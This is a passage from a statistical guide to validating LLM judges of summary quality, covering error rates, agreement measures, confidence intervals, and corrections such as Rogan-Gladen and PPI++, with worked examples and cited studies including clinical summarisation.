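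To correct this, Calderon and colleagues weight each item by the inverse of how common its label is, so that each label counts equally in total. If 95 of 100 summaries are good and 5 are bad, each good one gets a weight of 100/95, or about 1.05, and each bad one gets a weight of 100/5, or 20.

None of the six models from 2024 passed on SummEval as a whole when given only instructions, but two did when also given four rated examples. In the newer test, replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.60 to 0.65. Using GPT-5.6 Terra instead lowered it to 0.54, a larger drop than allowed.

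Another study concentrated on the rare bad summaries. Li, Wu and colleagues, in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, a paper for the 2025 NewSum workshop, counted ratings of 1 to 3 as bad and compared several models and the crowd workers with the experts. These are the results for GPT-4, one of the best judges they tested:

| Quality | Bad according to experts | GPT-4: good passed | GPT-4: bad caught | Crowd: good passed | Crowd: bad caught |
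|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 41% | 91% | 48% | 82% | 22% |
| Consistency | 10% | 96% | 71% | 78% | 17% |
| Fluency | 7% | 97% | 43% | 77% | 30% |
| Relevance | 21% | 76% | 69% | 86% | 17% |

GPT-4 missed more than a quarter of the unfaithful summaries and over half of those with poor fluency. The crowd workers did little better than chance on any of the four qualities. On consistency, they rejected 22% of the good summaries and 17% of the bad ones, so a company could not use their labels to check whether its judge was accurate.

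Combining GPT-4 with Llama 3 70B and Claude Sonnet raised F1 on unfaithful summaries slightly, from 0.69 for the best single model to 0.72. In 5% of the fluency cases the researchers reviewed, the models had correctly flagged spelling errors that the experts had let through.

A judge can also agree with people on average and still struggle with different summaries. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, tested this with 17 small open models, none larger than 14 billion parameters. They used a statistical model from educational testing, in which the odds of a rating being one point higher depend on four things:

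log(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = summary's quality − rater's strictness − difficulty of the criterion − threshold for the next point

P(c) is the probability of rating c. After fitting the model to the ratings, Cong and colleagues measured how far each summary's actual ratings were from the expected ones. If the expected rating is 4.2 for each of three raters and they give 5, 4 and 2, the average gap is (0.8 + 0.2 + 2.2) / 3, or about 1.1. The researchers call a summary hard for a group of raters when this gap is large.

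The people's and the models' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but their measures of difficulty correlated at only 0.15. By this measure, 75% of the summaries were hard for the models to rate on consistency, compared with 51% for people. On coherence, 35% were hard for the models and 57% for people.

Part of the low agreement on quality probably comes from the crowd workers. Using only the seven largest models raised the rank correlation from 0.37 to 0.41, and then using only the experts' ratings raised it to 0.69. The correlation for difficulty stayed below 0.1 in both cases.

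The size of the gap doesn't prove whether a judge is right or wrong, because judges that all make the same mistake can look consistent. Still, the result matters when deciding which summaries people should check, because the summaries that people find difficult are a poor guide to where a judge needs help. When people and models graded consistency, the numbers, negations and length of the source helped predict which summaries were easy for people but hard for the models, though the predictions were only moderately better than chance.

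### Comparing the judge with something cheaper

Human labels can also show whether a judge is worth its cost. For 120 hotel highlights, *Real-World Summarization* had about 20 reliable annotators each, and the researchers compared simple measures with the share of annotators who saw an error:

| Measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a small model trained to tell whether one text supports another | 0.67 |
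| Share of words that also appear in the hotel's description | 0.63 |
| BERTScore, which compares words by meaning | 0.57 |
| BLEU, which counts shared word sequences | 0.51 |
| LaBSE, which compares whole texts by meaning | 0.12 |

Counting shared words did almost as well as the best trained model and much better than LaBSE. An older model of the same kind as ModernBERT reached only 0.08 in a first trial. Word overlap probably works here because a highlight is a single short claim, and an invented detail, such as a view of the Hudson River, adds words that the description lacks. Word overlap would still miss a wrong date if that date appears elsewhere in the transcript.

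The comparison did not include large language models as judges, so it doesn't show that word overlap beats them. The researchers tested these models on a different task, marking the exact words that were wrong in another 496 highlights. On the shorter descriptions, GPT-4o marked 298 passages, while two groups of annotators marked 144 and 161. Telling the models to be more lenient and showing them a correct highlight made them mark even more passages.

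According to the study, no model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. Its figures support this only for the longer descriptions, where the two human groups had an F1 of 0.34 on the more lenient measure and GPT-4o reached at most 0.26. On the shorter ones, GPT-4o scored 0.27 and 0.29 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.28 against each other. The company's experts also rejected about half of these labels, so the study is better evidence of how hard the labelling was than of how good the judges were.

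### Using public labelled sets

Downloading a public dataset such as SummEval takes much less work than labelling 200 meetings. The dataset can quickly reveal whether the judge passes everything or misinterprets its prompt, and it lets the company compare its judge with published results. But it can't provide the judge's error rates on the company's own summaries, for three reasons.

First, the systems in SummEval date from 2021 or earlier, and several only copied sentences from the article. Current models write more smoothly and make different mistakes.

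In experiments by Omar and colleagues, whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model or the prompt. All 11 text models passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about persuasion. A judge that does well on news articles may therefore do badly on meetings, where people interrupt each other and change their minds.

The judge may also have seen the test data in training. Calderon and colleagues warn that this is possible for SummEval, which has been public for years. If the judge memorized some of the human ratings, its score would be too high, so a bad result on a public dataset is more informative than a good one. The company can avoid this problem by using its own private transcripts, preferably of meetings held after the judge's release.

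### Clinical summaries

Errors matter more when the source is a medical consultation. If a summary invents a penicillin allergy, a doctor may avoid the best drug for years, and nothing in the summary would look odd. The healthcare review by Li and colleagues covers studies published up to February 2026. Of these, 21 concern clinical documentation such as notes and discharge summaries.

In 13 studies of healthcare tasks, judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of cases, with a median of 83%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.59 and 0.88 in ten studies. The tasks ranged from counselling to checking the quality of medical images, so the median agreement is a poor guide to any one of them.

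The review is less positive about clinical summaries. It cites a study in which judges were poor at detecting made-up content and matched experts less closely than BERTScore did on some criteria.

Splitting a note into separate statements can help. In one study, a judge and clinicians agreed on 89% of 13,290 statements from hospital records. But if disagreements were independent, a note with 20 statements would still have at least one about 90% of the time (1 − 0.89^20 ≈ 0.90).

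A judge that agrees well with people on ordinary material may also agree much less when the material contains errors. In another study, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 after the researchers had altered the concepts. A hospital therefore needs to test the judge on text with invented details planted in it as well as on labelled real notes.

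The annotators should also record how serious each fault is. In the hotel study, only 2 of the 60 marked passages were likely to lead to a claim for compensation or serious damage to the company's reputation. A judge model grading clinical notes could catch most of the harmless slips but miss the one invented allergy, and a single detection rate would not show the difference. Annotators should base their labels on the recording or transcript rather than the clinician's own note, since the audit by Fox and colleagues showed that those notes also contain errors.

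## Measuring how well the judge separates good from bad

The company's judge passes 90 of 100 good summaries and catches 70 of 100 bad ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.80. Its J is:

J = good passed + bad caught − 1 = 0.90 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.60

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes everything or decides at random. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) / 2, so the two measures rank judges in the same order.

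Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, also depends on the share of summaries that are good. If 90% are good, the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.88, which is lower than the 0.90 of a judge that passes every summary. If only 10% are good, the first judge's accuracy drops to 0.72. The table shows how other common measures change with that share for the same judge.

| Measure | 90% good | 50% good | 10% good |
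|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Kappa | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| F1 for finding bad summaries | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| F1 for finding good summaries | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Precision (share of failed summaries that are bad) | 44% | 88% | 98% |

F1 also depends on which label counts as the positive. When 90% of the summaries are good, the same verdicts could have an F1 of 0.93 if "good" is the positive label and 0.54 if "bad" is.

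A judge can have high accuracy without catching any bad responses. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge agreed with the researchers on the faithfulness of 102 of 105 responses, an accuracy of 97%. But it had called every response faithful, including the three inaccurate ones, so its J was 0.

### Why J matters for comparing models

The pass rate for a model depends on its true share of good summaries, s:

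pass rate = good passed × s + (1 − bad caught) × (1 − s)

If a share s of a model's summaries are good, its pass rate with the company's judge is 0.9 × s + 0.3 × (1 − s), or 0.3 + 0.6 × s. If one model writes 80% good summaries and another 70%, their pass rates are 78% and 72%. The true difference of 10 points shrinks to 6 because the difference in pass rates equals the true difference multiplied by the judge's J of 0.60.

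A smaller difference is harder to tell from chance. If 80% of one model's summaries are good and 75% of the other's are, the company would need about 1,100 summaries per model with a perfect judge to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With this judge, it would need about 3,100. Correcting the pass rates for the judge's errors, as Lee and colleagues do, restores the size of the difference but doesn't reduce the number of summaries needed.

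Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, use this derivation to argue that people should choose judges by balanced accuracy. In one of their cases, two judges looked for rule violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 contained one:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
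| J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Judge B has higher accuracy and F1, but Collot and colleagues consider it the wrong choice. Accuracy is a particularly poor measure here because a judge that flagged nothing would score 0.92, higher than either judge.

But the choice is closer than J suggests. Judge A makes a difference between two models look about 25% larger than judge B does, but it also flags more responses, which increases the random variation in its results by about 24%. The two judges would therefore need almost the same number of responses to detect a small difference between models that break the rules about 8% of the time.

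In a second case, where 20% of the responses contain violations, balanced accuracy is slightly higher for a judge that would need about a third more responses than the other judge. J measures how much a difference shrinks but doesn't measure this random variation, so the company shouldn't choose a judge because of a small lead in J.

Collot and colleagues also ran a simulation that does include random variation. Each of its 100,000 scenarios had three made-up judges with random error rates and five made-up models with different violation rates. They then checked how often each measure picked the judge that ordered the most pairs of models correctly.

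| Measure used to choose | Picked the best judge | Average loss in correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 (mean of the F1 scores for the two labels) | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

The advantage of balanced accuracy over plain accuracy grew when violations were rare. But about half of the simulated judges did worse than guessing, and real candidate judges are likely to be much closer in quality. The paper also gives two different sample sizes for these results, so it is unclear how many labels they require.

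### When the judge is stricter with one model

The argument for J assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates for both models. Suppose 80% of each model's summaries are good, and the judge passes 90% of the good ones from either model. It catches 70% of the first model's bad summaries but only 55% of those from the second model, which belongs to the judge's own family. The pass rates are then 78% and 81%, a difference of 3 points between equally good models.

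Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general rule. In the terms used here, it is:

bias = (1 − bad caught) × share bad − (1 − good passed) × share good

error in the measured difference = bias for one model − bias for the other

In the example, the biases are −2 points for the first model and +1 point for the second, which produces the false 3-point difference.

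Crayton studied how different follow-up prompts affect models asked about invented cities, films and scientists. An automatic scorer had an F1 of 0.916 for detecting unsupported claims, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. The lowest and highest rates came from only 38 and 21 responses, and the differences across all six prompts could be due to chance.

A comparison on 300 matched cases gives stronger evidence. The scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims when the prompt expressed certainty than when it was neutral. Two other language models, used as reference raters, each found a difference of only 2.3 points. No human labelled the responses, so the true difference is unknown.

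Even a judge that agrees closely with people can lead to false findings. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated studies that applied significance tests directly to judges' scores. For scores from 1 to 5, the risk of a false finding was highest when a common version of kappa, a measure of agreement, was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range often called "almost perfect". For yes/no verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it.

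The company should therefore label summaries by every model it wants to compare and calculate both rates for each one.

### Measures for other uses

**Graded scores.** If the judge gives scores from 1 to 5, its J depends on where the company sets the pass mark. Suppose it scores the 200 labelled summaries like this:

| Pass mark | Good passed | Bad caught | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 95% | 0.55 |
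| 4 | 90% | 70% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 97% | 40% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 100% | 15% | 0.15 |

A ROC curve plots the share of good summaries the judge passes against the share of bad ones it passes, at every pass mark. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen good summary scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect judge and 0.88 for this judge.

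Comparing judges at a single pass mark can be misleading. The judge in the table catches 95% of bad summaries at one pass mark and 70% at another, with the same scores. Chen and colleagues point out that one judge can catch more faults than another at its default setting and still be worse across all settings. They recommend asking the judge for a score and applying the pass mark yourself, which also works with closed models.

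The area can also show that scores are informative even when they are too low overall. In the experiment by Haldar and colleagues, the two judges' fluency scores before rounding still had rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.30 with the experts' ratings.

The company still has to use one pass mark. It can compare judges by the area under the curve, then choose the mark with the highest J on its tuning set. For a judge that only answers yes or no, the area equals balanced accuracy.

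**Agreement with people.** Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa can help show whether a judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. Unlike a correlation, it is lower when a judge is consistently too harsh. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that scores every answer too low and has a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of 0.45. Of the 54 models tested, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 of those also had a high enough kappa.

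Kappa becomes unstable when nearly all labels are the same. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, two sets of ratings of a summary's form matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. Collot and colleagues also object to testing a judge with kappa because it measures agreement between raters rather than whether the judge is right. This objection is weaker when the labels are uncertain, as they often are for summaries.

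Raw agreement can also be misleading. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of the comparisons in MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, but had a kappa of 0.51. The first figure excludes ties, which probably explains part of the gap. A judge's rank can also depend on the test data. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on another benchmark.

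When a judge filters single summaries and people review every one it fails, precision determines how much of their time is wasted. With 1,000 summaries of which 10% are bad, the judge fails 70 bad ones and 90 good ones, so only about 44% of the failed summaries are bad. Of the 840 it passes, 30 are bad, so filtering reduces the share of bad summaries from 10% to 3.6%.

The change that raises J most may not be the one that raises precision most:

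| Judge | J | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.60 | 44% |
| Catches 85% of bad summaries instead of 70% | 0.75 | 49% |
| Passes 95% of good summaries instead of 90% | 0.65 | 61% |

The second row would be better for comparing models, and the third would save reviewers more time. *Dear Algo* (2026), a study of a recommendation system, also warns that a judge that ranks systems well may lack a suitable cutoff for accepting or rejecting single items.

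### Ranking systems or grading single summaries

A judge that makes many mistakes on individual summaries can still rank two models correctly, because random mistakes largely cancel out in an average. If 80% of one model's summaries are good and 70% of another's are, the company's judge misjudges about 15% of the summaries. With 1,000 summaries from each model, it would rank the better model first more than 99% of the time, provided its error rates are the same for both.

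*ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow instructions, measured how closely three judges agreed on model rankings and on single items. Their rankings of 14 models were almost identical, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98, but their kappa on single items was only 0.53 to 0.64. Even the two judges that agreed most gave different verdicts on about one item in 18.

A challenge in 2026 shows what a good ranking can hide. The teams built systems that wrote clinical notes directly from recordings of doctor-patient conversations. Chun, Garcia Perera and colleagues (2026), in *The Beyond Transcription Challenge*, describe two ways of grading the notes:

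- The official measure compared the medical concepts in each note with those in a reference note.
- A judge, Gemma 4 31B, compared the claims in each note with the transcript and did not see the reference.

Olev and Alumäe (2026), in *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations*, found a rank correlation of 0.91 between the official scores and the judge's faithfulness scores across 21 submissions. They warn that the two scores may agree less on individual notes. Both measures are automatic, so the correlation doesn't show that either one agrees with doctors.

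Chun and colleagues found that the measures agreed closely on the strongest systems but not on the weakest. The judge gave some notes high marks for readability even though they had nothing to do with the conversation. Other notes were very repetitive, which the official measure did not penalise because it counted each concept only once.

The measures also disagreed about two good systems. The judge scored one team, ASLP, higher for coverage than the winning team (4.69 compared with 4.50), but the official measure ranked it lower. ASLP often noted which symptoms the patient didn't have, as in "Denies cough, chest pain". The official measure counted cough and chest pain as present, and the reference notes rarely mentioned absent symptoms. Negation explained about 35% of the gap between the two teams' official scores. A hospital that used the official measure to check single notes could reject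 a note for correctly recording that a patient had no chest pain.

Rankings are not always reliable either. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges compare answers by nine chatbots in 4,000 cases where a user had already voted. The median kappa with the votes was 0.22, though each case had only one vote, so some of the disagreement reflects differences between users. The correlation between a judge's ranking of the chatbots and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Averaging over many cases removes random mistakes, but it can't correct a judge that consistently prefers different answers from people.

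Rankings are also hard to test because there are usually few systems to rank. *CHI* (2026), which proposes a measure of made-up content, treats a correlation above 0.6 as good enough for choosing between models. With the 16 systems in SummEval, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.84.

### What a small sample can show

If the judge catches 27 of 30 planted faults, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%. This is the Wilson interval, which Arawjo recommends for yes/no results on small samples, as does *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025):

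interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of faults, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 79% to 101%, but a share cannot exceed 100%.

If the judge catches all n faults in a test, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, calls this shortcut the "rule of three". For 30 faults, the upper limit is about 10%, or about 14% at 99% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for any confidence level.

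| Faults tested | 95% interval if the judge catches 90% | Highest plausible miss rate if it catches all |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% to 97% | 10% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | 3% |
| 300 | 86% to 93% | 1% |

These figures hold only if the tests are independent. The company learns less from thirty faults planted in copies of five summaries than from thirty faults planted in thirty different summaries.

In the running example, the intervals are 83% to 94% for the share of good summaries passed and 60% to 78% for the share of bad summaries caught, which puts J between about 0.5 and 0.7. Two judges with J values of 0.60 and 0.65 on separate sets of this size could easily be equally good. The company should test both judges on the same summaries, so that a few unusually hard ones affect both.

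Finding out whether a judge treats two models differently takes more labels. Crayton calculates that detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 20% and 30% takes about 292 labelled cases in each group.

### Deciding whether to accept the judge

The company should write down what counts as a pass before it sees the results, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends. Otherwise it is tempting to lower the standard for a judge that took weeks to build. Han and Kim had predicted a median ranking correlation above 0.8, so when it turned out to be 0.67, they had to report that the prediction had failed.

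The company could accept the judge as a whole only if the lower end of the 95% interval is at least 80% for the share of good summaries passed and at least 60% for the share of bad summaries caught. Its judge would meet both limits, the second only narrowly. The right limits depend on the company's needs, such as the smallest difference between models it wants to detect or the number of false alarms its reviewers can handle.

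Each check and each type of fault needs its own rule, because an overall figure can hide a failure. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with clinical labels that people had agreed on. The judges' overall kappas were 0.56 to 0.75, but their kappas on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) tests judges separately on each question of a legal checklist. It has 49 test cases, about ten for each of five areas of regulation, and a judge that made no mistakes in ten cases could still have an error rate of 26%.

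Suppose the company plants 60 faults of each type and wants the judge to catch at least 70%. It accepts the judge for a type of fault if the whole interval is above 70% and rejects it if the whole interval is below. If the interval includes 70%, the company runs one more batch, whose size it also fixed in advance.

| Fault | Caught, of 60 | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | 57 | 86% to 98% | Accept |
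| Invented sentence | 50 | 72% to 91% | Accept |
| Missing main point | 48 | 68% to 88% | Test another batch |
| Dropped hedge | 21 | 24% to 48% | Reject |

False alarms are harder to limit one check at a time because a summary must pass every check, so the false alarms add up. Even if a check fails none of 100 good summaries, its true false-alarm rate could be 3%. Ten checks with that rate would fail about a quarter of good summaries if their mistakes were independent. The company should therefore set a minimum share of good summaries that must pass the whole checklist, and use the results of each check to find the cause if the judge misses that minimum.

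What to change depends on how the judge failed:

| Result | What to change |
|---|---|
| Misses one type of fault | Add a rule and an example to the relevant check |
| One check fails many good summaries | Narrow the check, or remove it if it catches nothing that the others miss |
| Large area under the ROC curve but low J | Move the pass mark |
| Misses most types of fault | Confirm that the judge receives the whole transcript, then try another model |
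| Still misses a fault after these changes | Have people check for it, and state that the pass rate doesn't cover it |

After any change, including one to the software that runs the model, the company has to apply the same rule to new labelled summaries. Chun and colleagues found that their judge gave scores about 0.4 points higher on a 1-to-5 scale when they ran it with one program instead of another, and they don't know why. A shift like that could leave a ranking unchanged while moving many summaries across the pass mark.

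*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends catching such shifts by regularly rerunning a fixed set of cases, with an alert if results move by more than 5%. If the judge's verdicts vary by more than that between identical runs, the company should set a higher alert threshold.

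## Correcting and reporting the score

The company's judge passed 600 of the 1,000 summaries, but it makes mistakes, so the true share of good summaries may not be 60%. The company can use the 200 labelled summaries to measure how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, then estimate the true share from the pass rate.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The formula for the pass rate in terms of the true share of good summaries, s, simplifies to (1 − bad caught) + J × s. Solving for s gives the correction:

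s = (pass rate + bad caught − 1) / J

For the company, s = (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.50. With 500 good and 500 bad summaries, the judge passes 450 of the good ones and 150 of the bad ones, or 600 in all, which matches the pass rate of 0.60.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to judges. With the company's judge, it changes low pass rates a lot and raises high ones:

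| Pass rate | Corrected share of good summaries |
|---|---|
| 36% | 10% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 84% | 90% |

A judge with these error rates should pass between 30% and 90% of any large set. If it passed 93%, the formula would give 105%. Lee and colleagues cap such results at 100%, but a result far outside the range suggests the error rates are wrong for those summaries.

### How uncertain the corrected score is

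The corrected score depends on three estimates: the pass rate and the judge's two error rates. Lee and colleagues combine their uncertainties:

variance = [pass rate × (1 − pass rate) / n + (1 − s)² × bad caught × (1 − bad caught) / m₀ + s² × good passed × (1 − good passed) / m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of graded summaries, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled bad and good ones. For the company, the three terms in the brackets are:

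| Source | Calculation | Value | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 graded summaries | 0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 | 0.000240 | 24% |
| 100 labelled bad summaries | 0.50² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 100 | 0.000525 | 53% |
| 100 labelled good summaries | 0.50² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 100 | 0.000225 | 23% |

The sum is 0.00099. Dividing it by J² (0.36) gives a variance of 0.00275, and the square root of that is the standard error, 5.2 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 10 points either way. Lee and colleagues' full interval, which includes a small adjustment for limited samples, runs from 39% to 60%.

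Three-quarters of the variance comes from the labels. Grading 10,000 summaries instead of 1,000 would only reduce the margin from 10.3 to 9.1 points, while doubling the labels to 400 would reduce it to 8.1.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with the same error rates, using 1,000 graded items and 200 labelled ones. They ran the simulation 10,000 times for each true share, and their interval contained the true share about 95% of the time. An interval based only on the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. For the company, the raw interval would be 57% to 63%, which looks precise but excludes the true share of 50%.

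If the company ignored the judge and had people label 200 randomly chosen summaries, the margin would be 6.9 points, smaller than with the judge. When half the summaries are good and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones, its accuracy has to be above about 85% for the corrected score to have a smaller margin than human labels alone, even if it grades unlimited summaries. When 90% are good, its accuracy has to be above about 93%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on votes between chatbot answers was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

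The correction is most useful when the company can reuse its labels. If the small model keeps writing summaries of the same kind of meeting, the company can use the same 200 labels to correct the pass rate every month.

### Dividing the labels between good and bad summaries

Lee and colleagues give a rule for splitting a fixed number of labels:

bad labels / good labels ≈ (1 / pass rate − 1) × √((1 − bad caught) / (1 − good passed))

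They suggest labelling about ten summaries of each kind first, to get rough error rates for the formula. For the company, the ratio of bad to good summaries is 0.67 × 1.73, or about 1.15, so 107 of the 200 labels should go to bad summaries. The gain over an equal split is only about 0.1 points.

The split matters more when most summaries are good. If 90% were good, the pass rate would be 84%, and the rule would assign 50 labels to bad summaries and 150 to good ones. This would reduce the margin to 8.4 points, from 9.7 with an equal split, because the judge's errors on good summaries would affect far more verdicts.

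But people would have to read about 500 randomly chosen summaries to find those 50 bad ones, and those 500 labels alone would be enough to estimate the true share to within 2.6 points. The rule is therefore most useful when the company can find bad summaries by reading fewer summaries, for example by sampling more heavily from those the judge failed and weighting the results.

### Starting from the human labels instead

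Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts with the share of good summaries that people found in a random sample, then uses the judge to adjust for chance differences between that sample and the rest. PPI++ is a version that chooses the size of the adjustment to minimise the variance:

estimate = human-labelled share + λ × (pass rate on the unlabelled set − pass rate on the labelled set)

Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen summaries and find that 108 (54%) are good. The judge passes 125 of the same 200 (62.5%) but only 60% of the other 1,000. The sample was probably a little better than the rest, so the estimate should be lower than 54%.

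The best value of λ depends on how much a verdict reveals about a summary. In this sample, 97 of the 125 summaries that the judge passed were good (77.6%), compared with 11 of the 75 that it failed (14.7%). With n unlabelled and m labelled summaries:

λ = n / (n + m) × (share of passed summaries that are good − share of failed summaries that are good)

This gives λ = 0.83 × 0.629 = 0.52, so the estimate is 54 − 0.52 × 2.5 = 52.7%. If the judge's verdicts were uninformative, the two shares would be equal, λ would be 0, and the estimate would be the human share.

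These are the margins for each method if half the summaries are good, the judge has its usual error rates, and people label a random 200:

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±10.3 points |
| Human labels only | ±6.9 points |
| Plain PPI (λ = 1) | ±6.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.7 points |

Rogan-Gladen does worst because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores how many of the sampled summaries were good. Without the judge, people would have to label about 290 summaries to match PPI++, so the judge's 1,000 verdicts save about 90 labels.

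*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large random samples, plain PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that for yes/no labels no standard method has a lower variance than PPI++. The paper also compares the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other chatbots, using about 40 to 50 labelled votes per pair and two judges whose J was between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen.

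### When the labelled summaries come from a different set

PPI++ assumes that the labelled summaries are a random sample of the same kind of summaries as the unlabelled ones. Suppose the company labels 200 summaries in a month when 80% are good. A few months later the meetings are harder to summarise and only 50% are good, but the judge's error rates haven't changed. The judge passed 78% of the old summaries and passes 60% of the new ones. PPI++ with the old labels gives:

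80 − 0.47 × 18 ≈ 72%

Rogan-Gladen gives 50%, the correct answer, because it depends only on the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They kept the true share of good answers in the test set at 50% while varying the labelled set's share from 25% to 75%, and only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that PPI++ becomes Rogan-Gladen when λ equals 1/J, the value needed to correct for a change in the share of good summaries. In the example, 1/J is 1.67, so the corrected score is 80 − 1.67 × 18 = 50%. When labels are reused, this correction also magnifies errors in the pass rate. With a J of 0.2, a one-point error in the pass rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected score.

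| | Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| Labels it needs | Good and bad summaries, in any proportion | A random sample of the kind of summaries being scored |
| Share of good summaries changes | Can reuse old labels | Needs new labels |
| Judge's error rates change | Needs new labels | Needs new labels |
| Judge is weak | Margin grows very large | Falls back on the human labels |

The company's 100 good and 100 bad summaries are not a random sample, because people kept reading until they had 100 of each. The company should therefore use Rogan-Gladen with those labels. For a single important decision, it would do better to label a new random sample of the summaries in question and use PPI++.

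### How a correction can put the wrong model first

The company now considers a second small model, B. The judge passes 66% of B's summaries, compared with 60% of those by the current model, A. To save on labelling, the company corrects both with the error rates it measured on A:

A: (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 50%

B: (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 60%

But B's faults are subtler, and the judge catches only 55% of its bad summaries. It still passes 90% of the good ones, so J for B is 0.45:

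B: (0.66 + 0.55 − 1) / 0.45 ≈ 47%

B is slightly worse than A, but the shared correction widened B's false lead from 6 points to 10. Correcting both raw pass rates with the same error rates can never reverse their order, because the correction only divides the difference between them by J.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give the exact size of the error when one model's score is corrected with another's rates. With s as the true share of good summaries for the model being scored, it is:

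error = [s × (its good passed − the borrowed good passed) + (1 − s) × (the borrowed bad caught − its bad caught)] / J of the borrowed rates

For B, this is 0.533 × (0.70 − 0.55) / 0.60, or about 13 points. The scores put two models in the wrong order if the difference between their errors is larger than the true difference in quality, which is only 3 points here.

Even with 200 labels for each model, the company couldn't say that A is better. The margin of error on the difference would be about 18 points, so it could report only that B's lead had disappeared.

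### A sign reversal on exam questions

Fiedler found a reversal of this kind with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Two judges read each model's reasoning, without the final answer, and decided whether it led to the correct one. The true accuracy was known, and Gemma was 4.8 points better. The table gives the estimated difference in points, Gemma minus Qwen, with 95% intervals:

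| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
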